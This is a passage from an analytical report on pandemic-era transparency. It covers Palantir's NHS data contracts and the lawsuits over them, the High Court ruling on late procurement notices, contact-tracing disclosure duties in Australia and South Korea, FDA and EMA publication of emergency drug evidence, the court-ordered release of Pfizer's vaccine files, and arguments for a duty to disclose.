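### The £23 million contract and the lawsuit of 2021

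Palantir began a longer-term, paid contract with the NHS in December 2020. Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020) reports that the new contract ran for two years from 12 December. The health service awarded it through G-Cloud, a list of approved technology suppliers from which public bodies can buy without publishing a tender. openDemocracy and Foxglove broke the news on 21 December, nine days after the contract began. Journalists could by then read a redacted copy, so this disclosure was much faster than the one in June.

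By this time the emergency was a weaker reason for avoiding competition. The first contract had given Palantir nine months' experience with the data and the people who used it, an advantage no rival could match. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021) reported that Palantir had been trying to sell its services to NHS leaders since the summer of 2019. The government's documents make the £1 offer look more like a free sample than a donation, though there is nothing improper about a company looking for customers.

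In February 2021 openDemocracy sued, claiming that NHS England had awarded the contract without the required data protection assessment (Dyer, 2021, *Government faces legal action over £23m deal involving patient data*, *BMJ*). It also objected that the new contract went well beyond COVID-19, covering planning for Brexit and general business.

The case ended in March without a judgment. Computer Weekly's *Privacy campaigners hail legal victory over Hancock and Palantir* reports the two sides' differing accounts. openDemocracy declared victory, saying the government had agreed not to extend Palantir's contract beyond COVID-19 without consulting the public, and to ask panels of patients whether such companies should have a long-term role in the NHS. An NHS spokesperson replied that openDemocracy had dropped a "completely spurious claim" because it had no chance of winning. Foxglove answered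 that officials had repeatedly denied any need to consult the public until they were sued.

The two accounts differ mainly on whether the lawsuit caused the government to make its promises. openDemocracy did drop the case, and the NHS statement does not deny that the government made the promises. Foxglove invited the NHS to publish the correspondence so that people could judge for themselves. At least one news outlet had to correct its story. Marzouk's *Gov 'forced into major U-turn' on NHS deal with Palantir* first reported that openDemocracy had won a lawsuit. According to City A.M.'s *NHS hits back in legal row over £23m data deal with Palantir*, openDemocracy complained that even after the legal action, the government still refused to reveal key passages of the contract on what data went into the store.

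The health service promised in 2020 to close the store when the outbreak was contained. It kept collecting data after the notices expired in June 2022. NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store* page explains that hospitals and other bodies no longer had to send it confidential records, but regulation 3 permitted them to do so. This did not clearly break the promise, because the virus was still circulating, but it shows that the end of an emergency power can change little in practice.

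### The High Court on late contract notices

The dispute over the Data Store ended before a judge could rule on what the government owed the public, but a judge did rule on that question in a separate case about masks, gowns and other pandemic supplies. The Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings public interest lawsuits, and three opposition members of Parliament sued the health secretary in October 2020. Chamberlain (2021) gave judgment in *Good Law Project v Secretary of State for Health And Social Care* on 18 February 2021.

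British procurement law at the time let a public body award a contract without advertising it if extreme urgency made a tender impossible. Regulation 50 of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 still required the buyer to send a contract award notice for publication within 30 days of the award. The Cabinet Office reminded departments of this in March 2020, in the same guidance that told them they could buy without competition. The relaxation therefore came with a duty to disclose, and the case shows what happened when a department under great strain had to comply.

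The department did not do this for many contracts. By the time of the lawsuit, it had spent about £15 billion on protective equipment, according to research for the claimants, but had published only £2.68 billion worth of contracts. In late April, for example, the department agreed to buy £252 million of face masks from Ayanda Capital. It published the notice on 2 July and the contract in September. The claimants said the NHS could not use more than £160 million worth of the masks.

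The department gave several reasons for the delays. In the year before the pandemic it had awarded contracts worth about £1.2 billion, and by November 2020 it had awarded more than £17 billion for COVID-19 alone. It had brought in over 400 buyers from elsewhere in government, many of whom did not know its procedures. Information that would normally be kept in one system was spread across shared mailboxes and at least four other systems. Staff had to remove confidential passages from each contract and check each notice carefully, because they could not amend notices after publication.

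Chamberlain accepted nearly all of this as fact and found it understandable that officials had concentrated on saving lives. But it was no defence, as both sides agreed by the hearing. Regulation 50 makes no exception for a heavy workload or a public health emergency. The department argued instead that the court had no reason to intervene, since the notices had now been published.

He disagreed, partly because the duty to publish an award notice is particularly important when there has been no tender. After an open tender, the losing bidders already know that the government wanted to buy something, and one of them may complain if the process was unfair. Without a tender, a competitor "may have no idea" that the government was buying at all until the notice appears. He added that the notice's public function was "no less important during a pandemic". The National Audit Office, Parliament and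 the public all needed to know who was getting the money in time to ask questions about it.

The same reasoning allowed the Good Law Project to bring the case. Challenges to public purchasing normally come from companies that have lost business. But a company could not easily show that a late notice had cost it money, because it would have to prove that an earlier notice would have revealed grounds for a successful claim. If only companies could sue, in practice nobody would, so Chamberlain let the campaign group proceed. He did not let the members of Parliament do so, since one suitable claimant was enough. CMS Law-Now, a law firm's commentary service, considers this generous and expects campaign groups to keep finding such cases difficult.

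The department also had a policy of publishing the contracts themselves within 20 days. Until August 2020, its head of procurement believed the limit was 90 days. The department argued that the policy was only advice. Chamberlain ruled that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, and that nobody at the department had considered whether it had one. He called the workload "an excuse, not a justification". In England, at least, a court may therefore hold a government to a voluntary commitment to openness, such as the one the FDA made in 2020 to publish its reviews of emergency drugs.

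The department's figures on late publication were also wrong. It told the court that it had published notices on time for 127 of the 446 contracts awarded by 7 September, and for 303 of the 520 awarded by 7 October. While his judgment was still in draft, Chamberlain noticed that this was impossible, because the number published on time had risen by 176 while the number of contracts had risen by only 74. The department conceded the mistake and said that the true number of late notices was higher than the 217 its figures had implied.

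The court declared the delays unlawful but did not order the department to act, because it had nearly caught up. Chamberlain had "no doubt" that the lawsuit had sped up publication. The lawsuit had cost the government about £207,000 by the time of the hearing. The department might have saved much of this by admitting the breach when the claimants first wrote. It had admitted only to "technical breaches", and its barrister conceded that "technical" added nothing.

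### What the ruling left open

Chamberlain did not decide whether the government had been right to skip the tenders, whether it had chosen its suppliers fairly, or whether the supplies were any good. The last two questions belong to other court cases and to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's procurement report. He rejected the claim that officials had chosen to neglect transparency, because the head of procurement had denied it in writing and the claimants had not asked to cross-examine him.

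He also left two legal points unresolved. The parties disagreed over whether the 30 days began when the government chose a supplier or when it concluded the contract, and he used the later date because the department had broken the rule even then. He refused to consider a related duty to post basic details on the government's Contracts Finder website "within a reasonable time", since the claimants had raised it too late. The department would have contested that duty much harder, because a reasonable time may well be longer than usual during a pandemic, whereas the 30-day limit was fixed.

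Chamberlain doubted that a department can justify departing from its own policy with reasons it thinks of later, but he said that he did not have to decide, so this point also remains open. Some summaries make his view sound firmer than it was. Monckton Chambers' *Judgment in Good Law Project JR on publication of Covid-19 procurement notices* (2021), for example, states that the department would have had to decide on any departure at the time. Barristers from Monckton Chambers represented the government in the case.

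The ruling does not help much with patient records. An award notice gives the supplier, the price and the reason for the lack of competition. It does not cover what the supplier may do with the data it handles, and the regulations let the buyer withhold details if disclosing them would harm a company's commercial interests.

### Duties written for the purpose: Australia and South Korea

The British procurement rules that applied in the pandemic were general ones. Two other countries passed laws requiring disclosure about a specific use of people's data in an epidemic.

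Australia released COVIDSafe, a contact-tracing app that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, in April 2020. Someone who tested positive could agree to upload this record to a national database, and health officials would then call the contacts. The following month Parliament amended the Privacy Act to restrict the use of the data. The amendment also required the health minister to report every six months on the operation and effectiveness of the app and its database, and to present each report to Parliament. The privacy commissioner had to publish separate six-monthly reports on her supervision of the scheme.

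Effectiveness reports give the public a regular account of whether a measure worked, which the American follow-up studies and the British notices did not. But the minister only had to prepare each report "as soon as practicable" after the six-month period ended. The first period ended in November 2020, and the minister's report on it did not appear until 2021. Like "promptly" in the American law on emergency authorisations, this wording set no date after which a delay became unlawful.

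In November 2020 the office that supervises Australia's intelligence agencies reported that the agencies had incidentally collected data from the COVIDSafe app, though it had found no evidence that they had decrypted or used the data. After a change of government, the new health minister, Mark Butler, shut the app down in August 2022. He said that it had cost more than A$21 million and had found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed. Some 7.9 million people had registered, but fewer than 800 had agreed to upload their data. Reporting every six months did not prevent the spending, but it made it harder for ministers to claim that the app was a success.

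South Korea's duty dates from 2015, when the National Assembly amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act after a serious outbreak that year of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Article 76-2 lets health authorities obtain the personal information of patients and suspected contacts, including the location of their phones, without a judge's approval. The authorities must tell the people concerned that they have obtained the information, may use it only for controlling disease, and must destroy it when that work is finished.

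In May 2020, after an outbreak in nightclubs in Itaewon, Seoul, officials obtained phone-mast records for more than 10,000 people who had been in the area. Most of them had not been to the clubs. One of those people challenged the officials' power to obtain such records, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in April 2024.

Under the Korean duty, each person learns that her own records are involved, which she could not learn from a general report. Outsiders cannot easily tell how faithfully officials comply, because the notices go to individuals and the article does not require anyone to publish how many were sent. A person who receives no notice cannot know whether the authorities left her records alone or failed to notify her. The Australian duty has the opposite weakness, since a user could read that the app was failing without learning whether anyone had looked at her data. The two duties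 would work well together, and a deadline would make each more reliable.

Researchers have paid far more attention to keeping such data private than to reporting on its use. Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing app technology*, reviewed 97 papers on the ethics of contact-tracing apps and classed 33 under privacy and 8 under transparency.

### The Federated Data Platform

In November 2023 NHS England awarded Palantir a much larger contract to run the Federated Data Platform, software that connects data across the health service. The emergency was over, companies had competed for the work, and officials had seen how much trouble withholding a contract could cause them. If the disputes of 2020 and 2021 had changed how officials disclosed contracts, the change should have been visible in how they handled this one.

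| Contract with Palantir | Start | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| Data Store, £1 | March 2020 | The contract on 5 June 2020, hours before a planned lawsuit |
| Data Store, £23.5 million | December 2020 | A redacted contract within nine days |
| Federated Data Platform, £182 million | November 2023 | A contract with 417 of its 586 pages blank in late December 2023; a fuller version by 28 March 2024, after a legal threat |

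The health service did publish a document within about six weeks without a lawsuit, but only 169 of its pages had any visible text. Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024) reports that NHS England released a version with fewer redactions after the group took the first formal step towards suing. The restored passages included key sections on the protection of personal data. As with the Data Store, patients could read the terms that concerned them most only after a threat of legal action.

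NHS England admitted that it was still negotiating parts of the contract after signing it, including a section on personal data. Good Law Project's *NHS signed Palantir contract then carried on negotiating* cites a letter of 26 February 2024 from the health service's lawyers. Some of the blank pages may therefore have had no final text behind them. Because parties may still be agreeing terms when the publication deadline passes, a duty to publish within a set number of days would also have to cover later changes. The undisclosed amendment to Faculty's contract in 2020 had already shown the need for this.

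According to the Good Law Project, NHS England still had to complete a data protection assessment in March 2024, but had to do so before the platform could process any patient records. This was an improvement on the Data Store, for which the public never learned whether the assessment or the contracts came first.

The platform contract runs from November 2023 to February 2027 and has a published value of £182 million, according to the campaign website NHS For Sale. About two months of that first term remain as of December 2026, but the health service can extend it, since NHS England originally announced a deal of up to seven years. Palantir has now worked with the NHS for more than six years, starting with a £1 emergency contract that the public could not read.

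## Publishing the evidence on vaccines and drugs, 2020 to 2025

Regulators published the evidence on drugs and vaccines more readily than the British government published its contracts, but the FDA was slow to do so at first. On 28 March 2020 it issued its first emergency use authorization (EUA) for a COVID-19 treatment, covering two old malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine. The EUA allowed doctors to give them to hospital patients who had no practical way to join a clinical trial.

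### Hydroxychloroquine

In its public letter, the FDA described the clinical evidence as anecdotal. Its fact sheet for doctors listed the doses to use but included no evidence. Outsiders could therefore tell that the agency had no trial results, but not which laboratory studies and case reports had persuaded it or how it had weighed them against the drugs' known risk to the heart.

The FDA revoked the EUA on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it. By then a large randomised trial in British hospitals had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and doctors had reported heart problems in patients taking the drugs. The FDA also concluded that the doses in its fact sheet were unlikely to act against the virus. It published the memo explaining the original decision only after revoking the EUA.

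Publishing the memo in March could have shown doctors how little evidence the FDA had for hydroxychloroquine, although nobody knew yet that the drug failed. Three of the groups that the GAO interviewed said the public seemed to take an EUA as a recommendation of standard treatment. After this EUA, the FDA reported shortages of both drugs it covered, which made them harder to get for people who took them for approved uses.

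### The GAO's complaint and the FDA's promise

By November 2020 the FDA had authorised four COVID-19 treatments. The GAO compared what it had published about each.

| Treatment | EUA in 2020 | Evidence in the doctors' fact sheet | FDA review memo on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine | 28 March | No | No |
| Remdesivir | 1 May | Yes | No |
| Convalescent plasma | 23 August | No | Yes |
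| Bamlanivimab, a laboratory-made antibody | 9 November | Yes | No |

No treatment came with both. The FDA had also let doctors give hydroxychloroquine to a wider group of patients than remdesivir, although remdesivir had much better evidence. Doctors' decades of experience with hydroxychloroquine may have justified this, but nobody outside the agency could judge that without the reviews.

FDA officials told the GAO that publishing reviews consistently would be beneficial, but that federal law on trade secrets and confidential commercial information might prevent it unless the company agreed. The GAO replied that the FDA should look for a way to publish them and, if necessary, ask for the legal power to do so. The officials' legal concern was reasonable, but the FDA could have blacked out trade secrets in its emergency reviews, as it already did in its reviews of approved drugs.

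On 17 November 2020, the day the GAO published its report, the FDA promised to post its reviews of emergency drugs and vaccines. The promise covered decisions to issue, revise or revoke an EUA, but Oakes reported that the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, qualified it with the words "to the extent appropriate and permitted by law". The FDA would wait until it had finished each review, and could remove anything exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, including trade secrets. Hahn did not mention requests that the FDA refused, so a company could expect a refusal to stay private.

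Within those limits, the FDA did what it had promised. It released summaries for three treatments and detailed decision memos for two vaccines, and the GAO later closed its recommendation as implemented. The GAO judged the summaries similar to those the FDA publishes when it approves a drug.

The FDA was even quicker with the vaccines. Hahn had said that an advisory committee would discuss each vaccine in public before the agency decided. For the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the FDA posted its analysis of the trial on 8 December 2020, the committee met on 10 December, and the agency issued the EUA the next day. An outside scientist who found a serious mistake in the analysis could have raised it before the vaccination campaign began.

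The FDA was still publishing the reasons for its decisions in 2025. When it revoked Pfizer's remaining emergency use authorization for a vaccine that year, it released a memo that included the company's objections, one of which was that children partway through a course might have trouble finishing it.

### The European Medicines Agency

The EMA was already more open than the FDA. Its 2014 policy of publishing clinical study reports applied even when it refused a medicine or the company withdrew the application. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk (2023), in *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*, report that in the first year the agency released more than 3,000 documents on 50 medicines, and that redactions to protect commercial secrets covered 0.01 per cent of the pages. If that is typical, trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold a whole trial report, because blacking out a few lines is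 enough to protect them.

The EMA then suspended the policy in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. In September 2020 it said it would publish clinical data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines despite the suspension, as Mezher (2020) reported in *EMA to require clinical data publication for COVID-19 related products*. This partly restored, for one disease, what the EMA had recently done for every new medicine. Other measures were new, and the EMA lists them on its *Transparency* page, which compares them with its ordinary practice before the pandemic.

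| What the EMA published | Ordinary practice | COVID-19 products |
|---|---|---|
| Products that had received its scientific advice | Nothing | A list |
| Product information | With the assessment report | In English, within a day of a favourable opinion |
| Assessment report | At least two weeks after authorisation | Ideally within seven days |
| Plan for managing the product's risks | A summary | The full plan and major updates |
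| Clinical trial data | Suspended | After authorisation and after major changes |
| Monthly safety updates on vaccines | None | January 2021 to December 2022 |

The EMA warned that it could not always meet the seven-day target. Remdesivir was an early test of the policy on clinical data, and the EMA's *Extra transparency measures for COVID-19 vaccines and therapeutics* announced the release of the drug's trial evidence. Drug companies did not publicly resist. EFPIA, the European industry's trade body, and its international counterpart jointly supported the measures and encouraged other regulators to follow the EMA's example.

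The EMA dates these measures to the emergency, from 2020 to 2023. The monthly safety updates stopped before the World Health Organization declared the emergency over in May 2023. From August 2023 the EMA published the companies' periodic safety reports and its own assessments of them. These are more detailed than the updates but appear less often. Ordinary practice also improved when the EMA resumed publishing clinical data on new medicines in September 2023. The law firm Covington & Burling notes that this policy covers only data submitted with marketing applications, and that separate rules govern what companies must publish in the EU's database of clinical trials.

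In 2025 the EMA also began posting the manufacturing, laboratory and animal data from the files on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, including measurements of leftover DNA. It had already given some of this data to people who requested it under the EU's access-to-documents law. The EMA said the release was in line with its pandemic measures, although the emergency had been over for two years and the vaccines had been in use for more than four.

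### Article 17

The EU has made part of this practice compulsory for future emergencies. Under Article 17 of Regulation (EU) 2022/123, adopted in January 2022, the EMA must publish four things when it handles a medicine relevant to a recognised public health emergency and the medicine receives marketing authorisation:

- the product information, with the conditions of use;
- the assessment report, as soon as possible and, where possible, within seven days;
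- the clinical data the company submitted, where possible within two months, after removing personal details and commercial secrets;
- the full risk management plan and its updates.

Companies and other sponsors also have duties while the emergency lasts. If they run a trial in the EU of a medicine that might help, they must publish the protocol when the trial starts and a summary of the results in less than the year that the ordinary rules allow.

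This is a surplus duty because it goes beyond the EMA's ordinary practice when the regulation was adopted. It also sets deadlines in days, which the American law on EUAs does not. The words "where possible" weaken those deadlines, but an agency that misses one at least has to explain why it could not meet it. The article does not require monthly safety updates, which were the only regular reports to Europeans on what was happening to people after vaccination. It applies only if the European Commission formally recognises an emergency, so a fast approval outside one would require only the ordinary disclosure.

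### "Too little, too late" in Canada

Under regulations in force since 2019, Health Canada also publishes companies' clinical data once it has decided on a product, and it later posted trial documents on COVID-19 vaccines under these rules. Edmonds and colleagues argued in November 2020 that data released at approval come too late for many decisions in a pandemic, because people form their views of a drug and governments order it while the trials are still running.

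Canada's temporary orders made this worse. They let a company submit its evidence in instalments, or rely on approval by one of at least seven foreign regulators. Health Canada aimed to authorise new trials within 14 days. It published lists of the applications it had received and a summary of its decision on remdesivir, but almost nothing about the trials it was allowing. One medical device authorised under the orders had already been recalled.

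The critics were most concerned about people in trials. Some trials combined the first small safety test with the larger test that follows it, which exposes more volunteers before anyone has studied the first results. When a volunteer in the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine trial developed severe neurological symptoms, outsiders could not see whether the researchers had added the risk to the consent form before the trial resumed. Publishing a blank consent form costs almost nothing and reveals no trade secrets, so this is the easiest of the critics' demands to accept. Their case for publishing correspondence between companies and regulators is weaker, because officials may write less frankly if they expect their letters to be made public soon afterward.

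Events in the vaccine trials supported Edmonds and colleagues' argument for early disclosure. Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca voluntarily published their protocols in autumn 2020. Edmonds and colleagues could see from these that the companies planned to look at the results before the trials ended, and they worried that good early results would lead the companies to vaccinate the placebo group. The FDA had asked for plans to keep collecting placebo-controlled data after an emergency use authorization. But once their vaccines were authorized, Pfizer and Moderna offered them to volunteers who had received the placebo, and most accepted. There were strong ethical reasons to make the offer, but it meant that no later disclosure could include a long comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers.

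According to Edmonds and colleagues, Health Canada already had ample legal power to release more and needed only to use it.

### The Pfizer vaccine file

The longest dispute in the United States was over Pfizer's evidence rather than the FDA's review of it. It began on 27 August 2021, four days after the FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine an ordinary licence, with the *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2021) from Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency. The group exists only to publish the files on COVID-19 vaccines.

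Under an FDA regulation, once the agency has licensed a vaccine, all the safety and effectiveness data in its file are "immediately available for public disclosure unless extraordinary circumstances are shown". This vaccine had been in use under an emergency use authorization (EUA) for more than eight months before it was licensed, but the regulation did not apply until then.

The FDA refused to put the request ahead of others, and the group sued on 16 September. The agency then proposed to release 500 pages a month. It estimated that the file had more than 300,000 pages, so the last would have appeared in about 2076. Snopes' *Does FDA Want Until 2076 To Release Vaccine Data?* (2021) explained that the FDA had proposed a rate of work it considered fairly standard, and had not asked to hide the data until then, as many people online had concluded. In its December 2021 brief, the FDA offered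 more than 12,000 pages by the end of January and then 500 a month as "a floor, not a ceiling". The file's estimated length had risen to 450,000 pages, which would take 75 years to release at that minimum rate.

Judge Mark Pittman of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the proposal in his *Order* (2022) of 6 January. He accepted that the request might be a heavy burden, but doubted that the FDA had anything more important to do than assure Americans that nobody had rushed the vaccine. He also held that "stale information is of little value". He ordered the FDA to hand over the 12,000 pages by 31 January and then 55,000 every 30 days, 110 times the FDA's minimum. In February he adjusted the schedule, which rose to 80,000 pages a month in early summer.

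The FDA kept to the schedule but had badly underestimated the size of the file. Everyone expected the agency to finish releasing it by November 2022. In the court's *Order* (2023), issued that May in a second case, Pittman noted that the file had about 1.2 million pages and that the agency had released 64 per cent of them. At 500 pages a month, releasing them all would have taken 200 years.

The second case concerned Moderna's vaccine for adults and Pfizer's for children aged 12 to 15. The group brought it with the parents of a girl who had fallen seriously ill directly after her second dose in Pfizer's trial. The FDA proposed a schedule of at least 23.5 years, but Pittman gave it until the end of June 2025 (the order mistakenly says 31 June).

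### The missing EUA file

The FDA released its last batch of documents from the first case on 1 November 2023 and told the court in December that it had finished. It had produced 1,200,874 pages. In July 2024, it acknowledged that it had found another file and not released it. That file was about a million pages long and contained the evidence for the emergency use authorization.

The FDA argued that the group had asked for the licence file, and that an EUA is a separate application under a different legal standard. Pittman agreed that the two were distinct but ruled against the agency in *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2024). The request covered anything that Pfizer had submitted with its licence application or incorporated into it by reference, and the FDA had said in a 2021 press release that the application "builds on" the data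 behind the EUA. A press release is weak evidence of what a company formally incorporated. But the FDA could have asked the court about the EUA file during the 22 months it spent releasing pages, and it did not mention that the file existed. Pittman ordered the agency to release it by 30 June 2025.

The FDA asked Pittman to suspend that order indefinitely. The branch that handles such requests had begun with ten people. The agency had hired 14 more, but said that each needed two years of training. Pittman refused in the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) and accused the FDA of trying to hide the file. He reasoned that an agency able to review the vaccine in record time could surely release the documents in seven months. The comparison is unfair to the staff, because reviewers can concentrate on the key results, while someone removing patients' details has to read every page. His stronger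 point was that the FDA had never appealed against his orders and had largely complied with them. Its original rate of 500 pages a month evidently reflected how many people it had assigned to the work.

It is unclear whether the FDA met the June deadline. According to the Department of Justice's summary of a 31 July ruling, *Wright v. HHS* (2025), a judge in Washington still accepted the two Texas cases as a reason for the FDA to delay other work. The two cases together covered about 5.7 million pages.

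The man who lost that ruling had asked for safety records on COVID-19 vaccines, and he had to wait another six months, partly because someone else had sued over the same vaccines first. In the Department of Justice's *Informed Consent Action Network v. FDA* (2024), a group seeking trial protocols for Boostrix, a vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough, also had to wait until after the June deadline. The judge calculated that the FDA needed to release at least 230,000 pages a month to meet that deadline.

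The release seems to have had little effect on medical decisions. The main results had been public since December 2020, and the files arrived too late to guide many people deciding whether to be vaccinated. Three weeks after the FDA withdrew its emergency permission for the original vaccine in April 2023, in favour of an updated version, more than a third of the file on the original was still unreleased. There is no clear sign that any regulator changed its mind about the vaccine because of the files. The release is still valuable because anyone can now check the FDA's account of the trial against Pfizer's own documents.

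### Data on individual volunteers

A researcher who wants to repeat a trial's analysis, perhaps with a different definition of illness or for a different age group, needs each volunteer's records. A clinical study report, the kind of document Roche had withheld on Tamiflu, is very detailed but mostly presents the company's own analysis.

The EMA did not fill this gap. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reported in 2020 that the agency would publish "full deidentified clinical trial data" on COVID-19 products. The EMA published reports with the identifying details removed, not the volunteer-by-volunteer data that this phrase suggests. Its 2014 policy had promised a second phase that would make individual data available, but according to Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, the EMA had still not begun that phase in 2023.

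Companies had their own policies on sharing trial data. Pfizer indicated that in May 2025, two years after the listed completion date of its main vaccine trial, it would start considering researchers' requests for the trial's data, though it could still refuse them.

Some data on individual volunteers did come out in the United States, as a by-product of the Texas lawsuit. The licence file included some of the trial's data tables and the forms on which doctors had recorded what happened to individual volunteers, all with names and other identifying details removed. The FDA finished releasing the file 18 months before Pfizer was due to consider its first request. The data came in monthly batches, in the order the FDA processed them, mixed in with the rest of the file, so researchers had to do a lot of sorting before they could analyse anything. For most other COVID-19 products, anyone who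 wanted the same kind of data had to ask the company.

### By choice, by statute and by court order

| Basis | What became public | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | FDA analysis of Pfizer's vaccine trial | Three days before the EUA |
| Choice | FDA memo on convalescent plasma | The day of the EUA |
| Choice | EMA assessment reports on COVID-19 products | Target of seven days after authorisation |
| Choice | FDA memo on hydroxychloroquine | 79 days after the EUA |
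| Choice | Manufacturing and animal data on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines (EMA) | From 2025, over four years after authorisation |
| Statute | FDA summaries on hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, under the Freedom of Information Act | About three months after each EUA |
| Statute | FDA reviews for remdesivir's ordinary approval | Due within 30 days of approval, nearly seven months after the EUA |
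| Court order | Pfizer's licence file | 26 months after the request |
| Court order | Pfizer's EUA file | Deadline 46 months after the request |

Voluntary disclosure was usually the fastest, partly because regulators chose to publish their own documents, which were short, recent and written by people who knew which passages were confidential. The courts dealt with millions of pages that belonged to companies and that nobody had prepared for publication. A statute requiring the FDA to post a memo on the day of each EUA would probably work as quickly as the voluntary practice, and a future commissioner could not drop the requirement.

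No American authority chose to publish Pfizer's evidence, and the rule that eventually made it public applied only because Pfizer had sought an ordinary licence. The rule would not have applied to a company that stopped at an EUA. Even for Pfizer, the file on the emergency decision was the last that the court ordered the FDA to release, four and a half years after the agency had relied on it.

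## Is disclosure owed? The arguments of principle

No American rule required the FDA to publish the evidence behind an emergency authorisation once people were using the product. Congress could write such a rule, but companies and officials would reasonably ask why they owe the public anything.

Supporters of a duty to disclose can answer in three ways. Publication can partly replace the check that officials removed (substitution). It can give the public something in return for taking on extra risk (reciprocity). And officials who suspend a rule should have to explain why they did it and what happened (accountability).

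All of these answers depend on when Congress imposes the duty. If Congress had announced in March 2020 that companies would have to publish the evidence for every emergency product, a company that disliked those terms could have chosen not to offer one. A duty imposed now would bind companies that made their decisions years ago. Some arguments that strongly support a duty announced in advance give little support to one imposed now.

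### Substitution

Early in the pandemic, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, expected that hospitals and governments might suspend the usual rules on consent and privacy. In *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation* (2020), he argued that researchers who built prediction models from patients' records without explicit permission would carry "a higher burden of transparency and accountability". He wanted a clear public record of how they had obtained the data and how they had built and tested the model.

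The argument also applies to tests and drugs:

1. An ordinary check protects people because someone other than the maker looks for problems, or because patients can refuse.
2. When officials remove the check, the problems it might have caught can still occur.
3. Outsiders can catch some of those problems if they see the evidence.
4. So whoever holds the evidence should publish it.

The pandemic gave good support for the third step. Leslie relied on the first version of the review by Wynants and colleagues, who could find faults in other researchers' models because those researchers had described them publicly. Chamberlain reasoned similarly about British contracts when he held that an award notice matters more if there was no tender. However, outsiders can do only part of a regulator's work, because they can read the evidence as the FDA's staff would have done but cannot refuse permission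 or order a recall.

The objection is that later scrutiny does nothing for people who have already taken the drug or trusted the test. A patient given hydroxychloroquine in April 2020 gained no protection from a memo published in June. If checks are meant to prevent harm, publishing their results after the harm is a poor replacement for checking before the drug or test is used.

How much disclosure can help people choose depends on how many have yet to use the product. If patients start using a device at a steady rate over 30 months, evidence published after three months can inform the choices of nine patients in ten, while evidence published on the last day can inform none. The hydroxychloroquine memo came out on the last day of the drug's emergency authorisation. But CLEWICU still had its emergency authorisation nearly six years after the FDA first granted it, so evidence published in the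 second or third year could have reached many doctors in time.

People who have already used a product can sometimes act on late evidence too. Someone with a false antibody result can stop relying on it, and a family whose teenager keeps falling asleep can tell the doctor that the teenager was vaccinated. Patients whose records went to a company can't undo the transfer, but they can ask the government to stop sharing records or to make the company delete the data.

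The objection doesn't defeat the substitution argument, but it shows that the argument mainly supports early publication. Once a product has left the market and its users can do nothing with the evidence, outside scrutiny can do little to protect them. Disclosure of the evidence on a long-abandoned product therefore needs a different justification.

The substitution argument also gives a rough measure of how much to publish. Where the FDA reviewed a product on less evidence than usual, outsiders lack its review and the results of any study it postponed. Publishing the review is parity, but publishing the postponed study can go beyond parity, as it would have for the Tiger Tech armband. Where nobody reviewed the product, outsiders would need to see what a reviewer would have seen, which is much more than the FDA normally publishes. For an antibody test, that means the full validation study.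 The argument therefore supports a surplus duty where officials checked least.

The duty would fall on whoever holds the evidence, whether or not they did anything wrong. The maker holds it for an unreviewed test, the body that shared patients' records and the organisation that received them hold it for those records, and the researchers hold it for Leslie's prediction models.

A government can impose this kind of duty late and still get most of the benefit, as long as the evidence exists and people are still using the product. But it can't get evidence that nobody collected. By waiting, it also loses the chance to motivate companies to do their validation studies properly by telling them from the start that outsiders will read them.

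### Reciprocity

The reciprocity argument is that someone who gains from a risk that others bear usually owes them something. Emergency access lets a maker sell its product sooner. Patients also get the product sooner, but they take a greater chance that it will fail or harm them. In the United States they also lose most of their right to sue, and as taxpayers they may have paid for the product. The maker can meet its obligation to them fairly easily by disclosing how the risk turned out.

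The loss of the right to sue is the most distinctive part of the American case. Under the PREP Act, the health secretary issues a declaration identifying a threat and the products meant to counter it. Injured patients then generally cannot sue the companies that make and distribute those products, or the doctors and pharmacists who provide them. The exception for wilful misconduct covers only death and serious physical injury. The patient or family must sue in the federal court in Washington and prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

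An injured patient can apply instead to a federal compensation programme. It covers medical bills and lost income that insurance does not, and it pays death benefits to survivors, but it pays nothing for pain and suffering. The deadline is generally one year from the day the patient received the product.

That deadline gives patients a practical interest in early disclosure, because they can't claim compensation if they learn of the possible cause too late. A Finnish teenager who received Pandemrix in October 2009 would have waited ten months for the first public warning about narcolepsy. Under the American rule, the family would then have had about two months to apply. If the warning had come three months later, they would have missed the deadline, unless the government added narcolepsy to its official table of injuries, which gives people another year.

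The US government committed up to $955 million to help Moderna develop and test its vaccine. Pfizer took no US government money for development, but the government agreed in July 2020 to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. Taxpayers have a better claim to see research they funded than research behind a product they bought, because a buyer receives the product in return for the payment. Still, a government that buys 100 million doses can ask for the trial data as a term of the sale, and it has far more power to insist than an ordinary patient does.

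A company can reply that it received no favour. Governments relaxed the rules because they needed tests and vaccines, and they offered immunity because companies might otherwise have withheld their products. On this view, the company helped the public at the public's request and owes it no disclosure, just as someone who helps a neighbour put out a fire doesn't owe the neighbour a report afterwards.

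This describes some companies well, but a relaxation can help both sides. The 164 sellers of antibody tests in April 2020 included firms with no experience of diagnostics, and no government had asked those firms for help. Even a company that charges almost nothing may gain, as Palantir did from its £1 contract. If both sides gain, they have made an exchange, and the public can reasonably make disclosure one of its terms.

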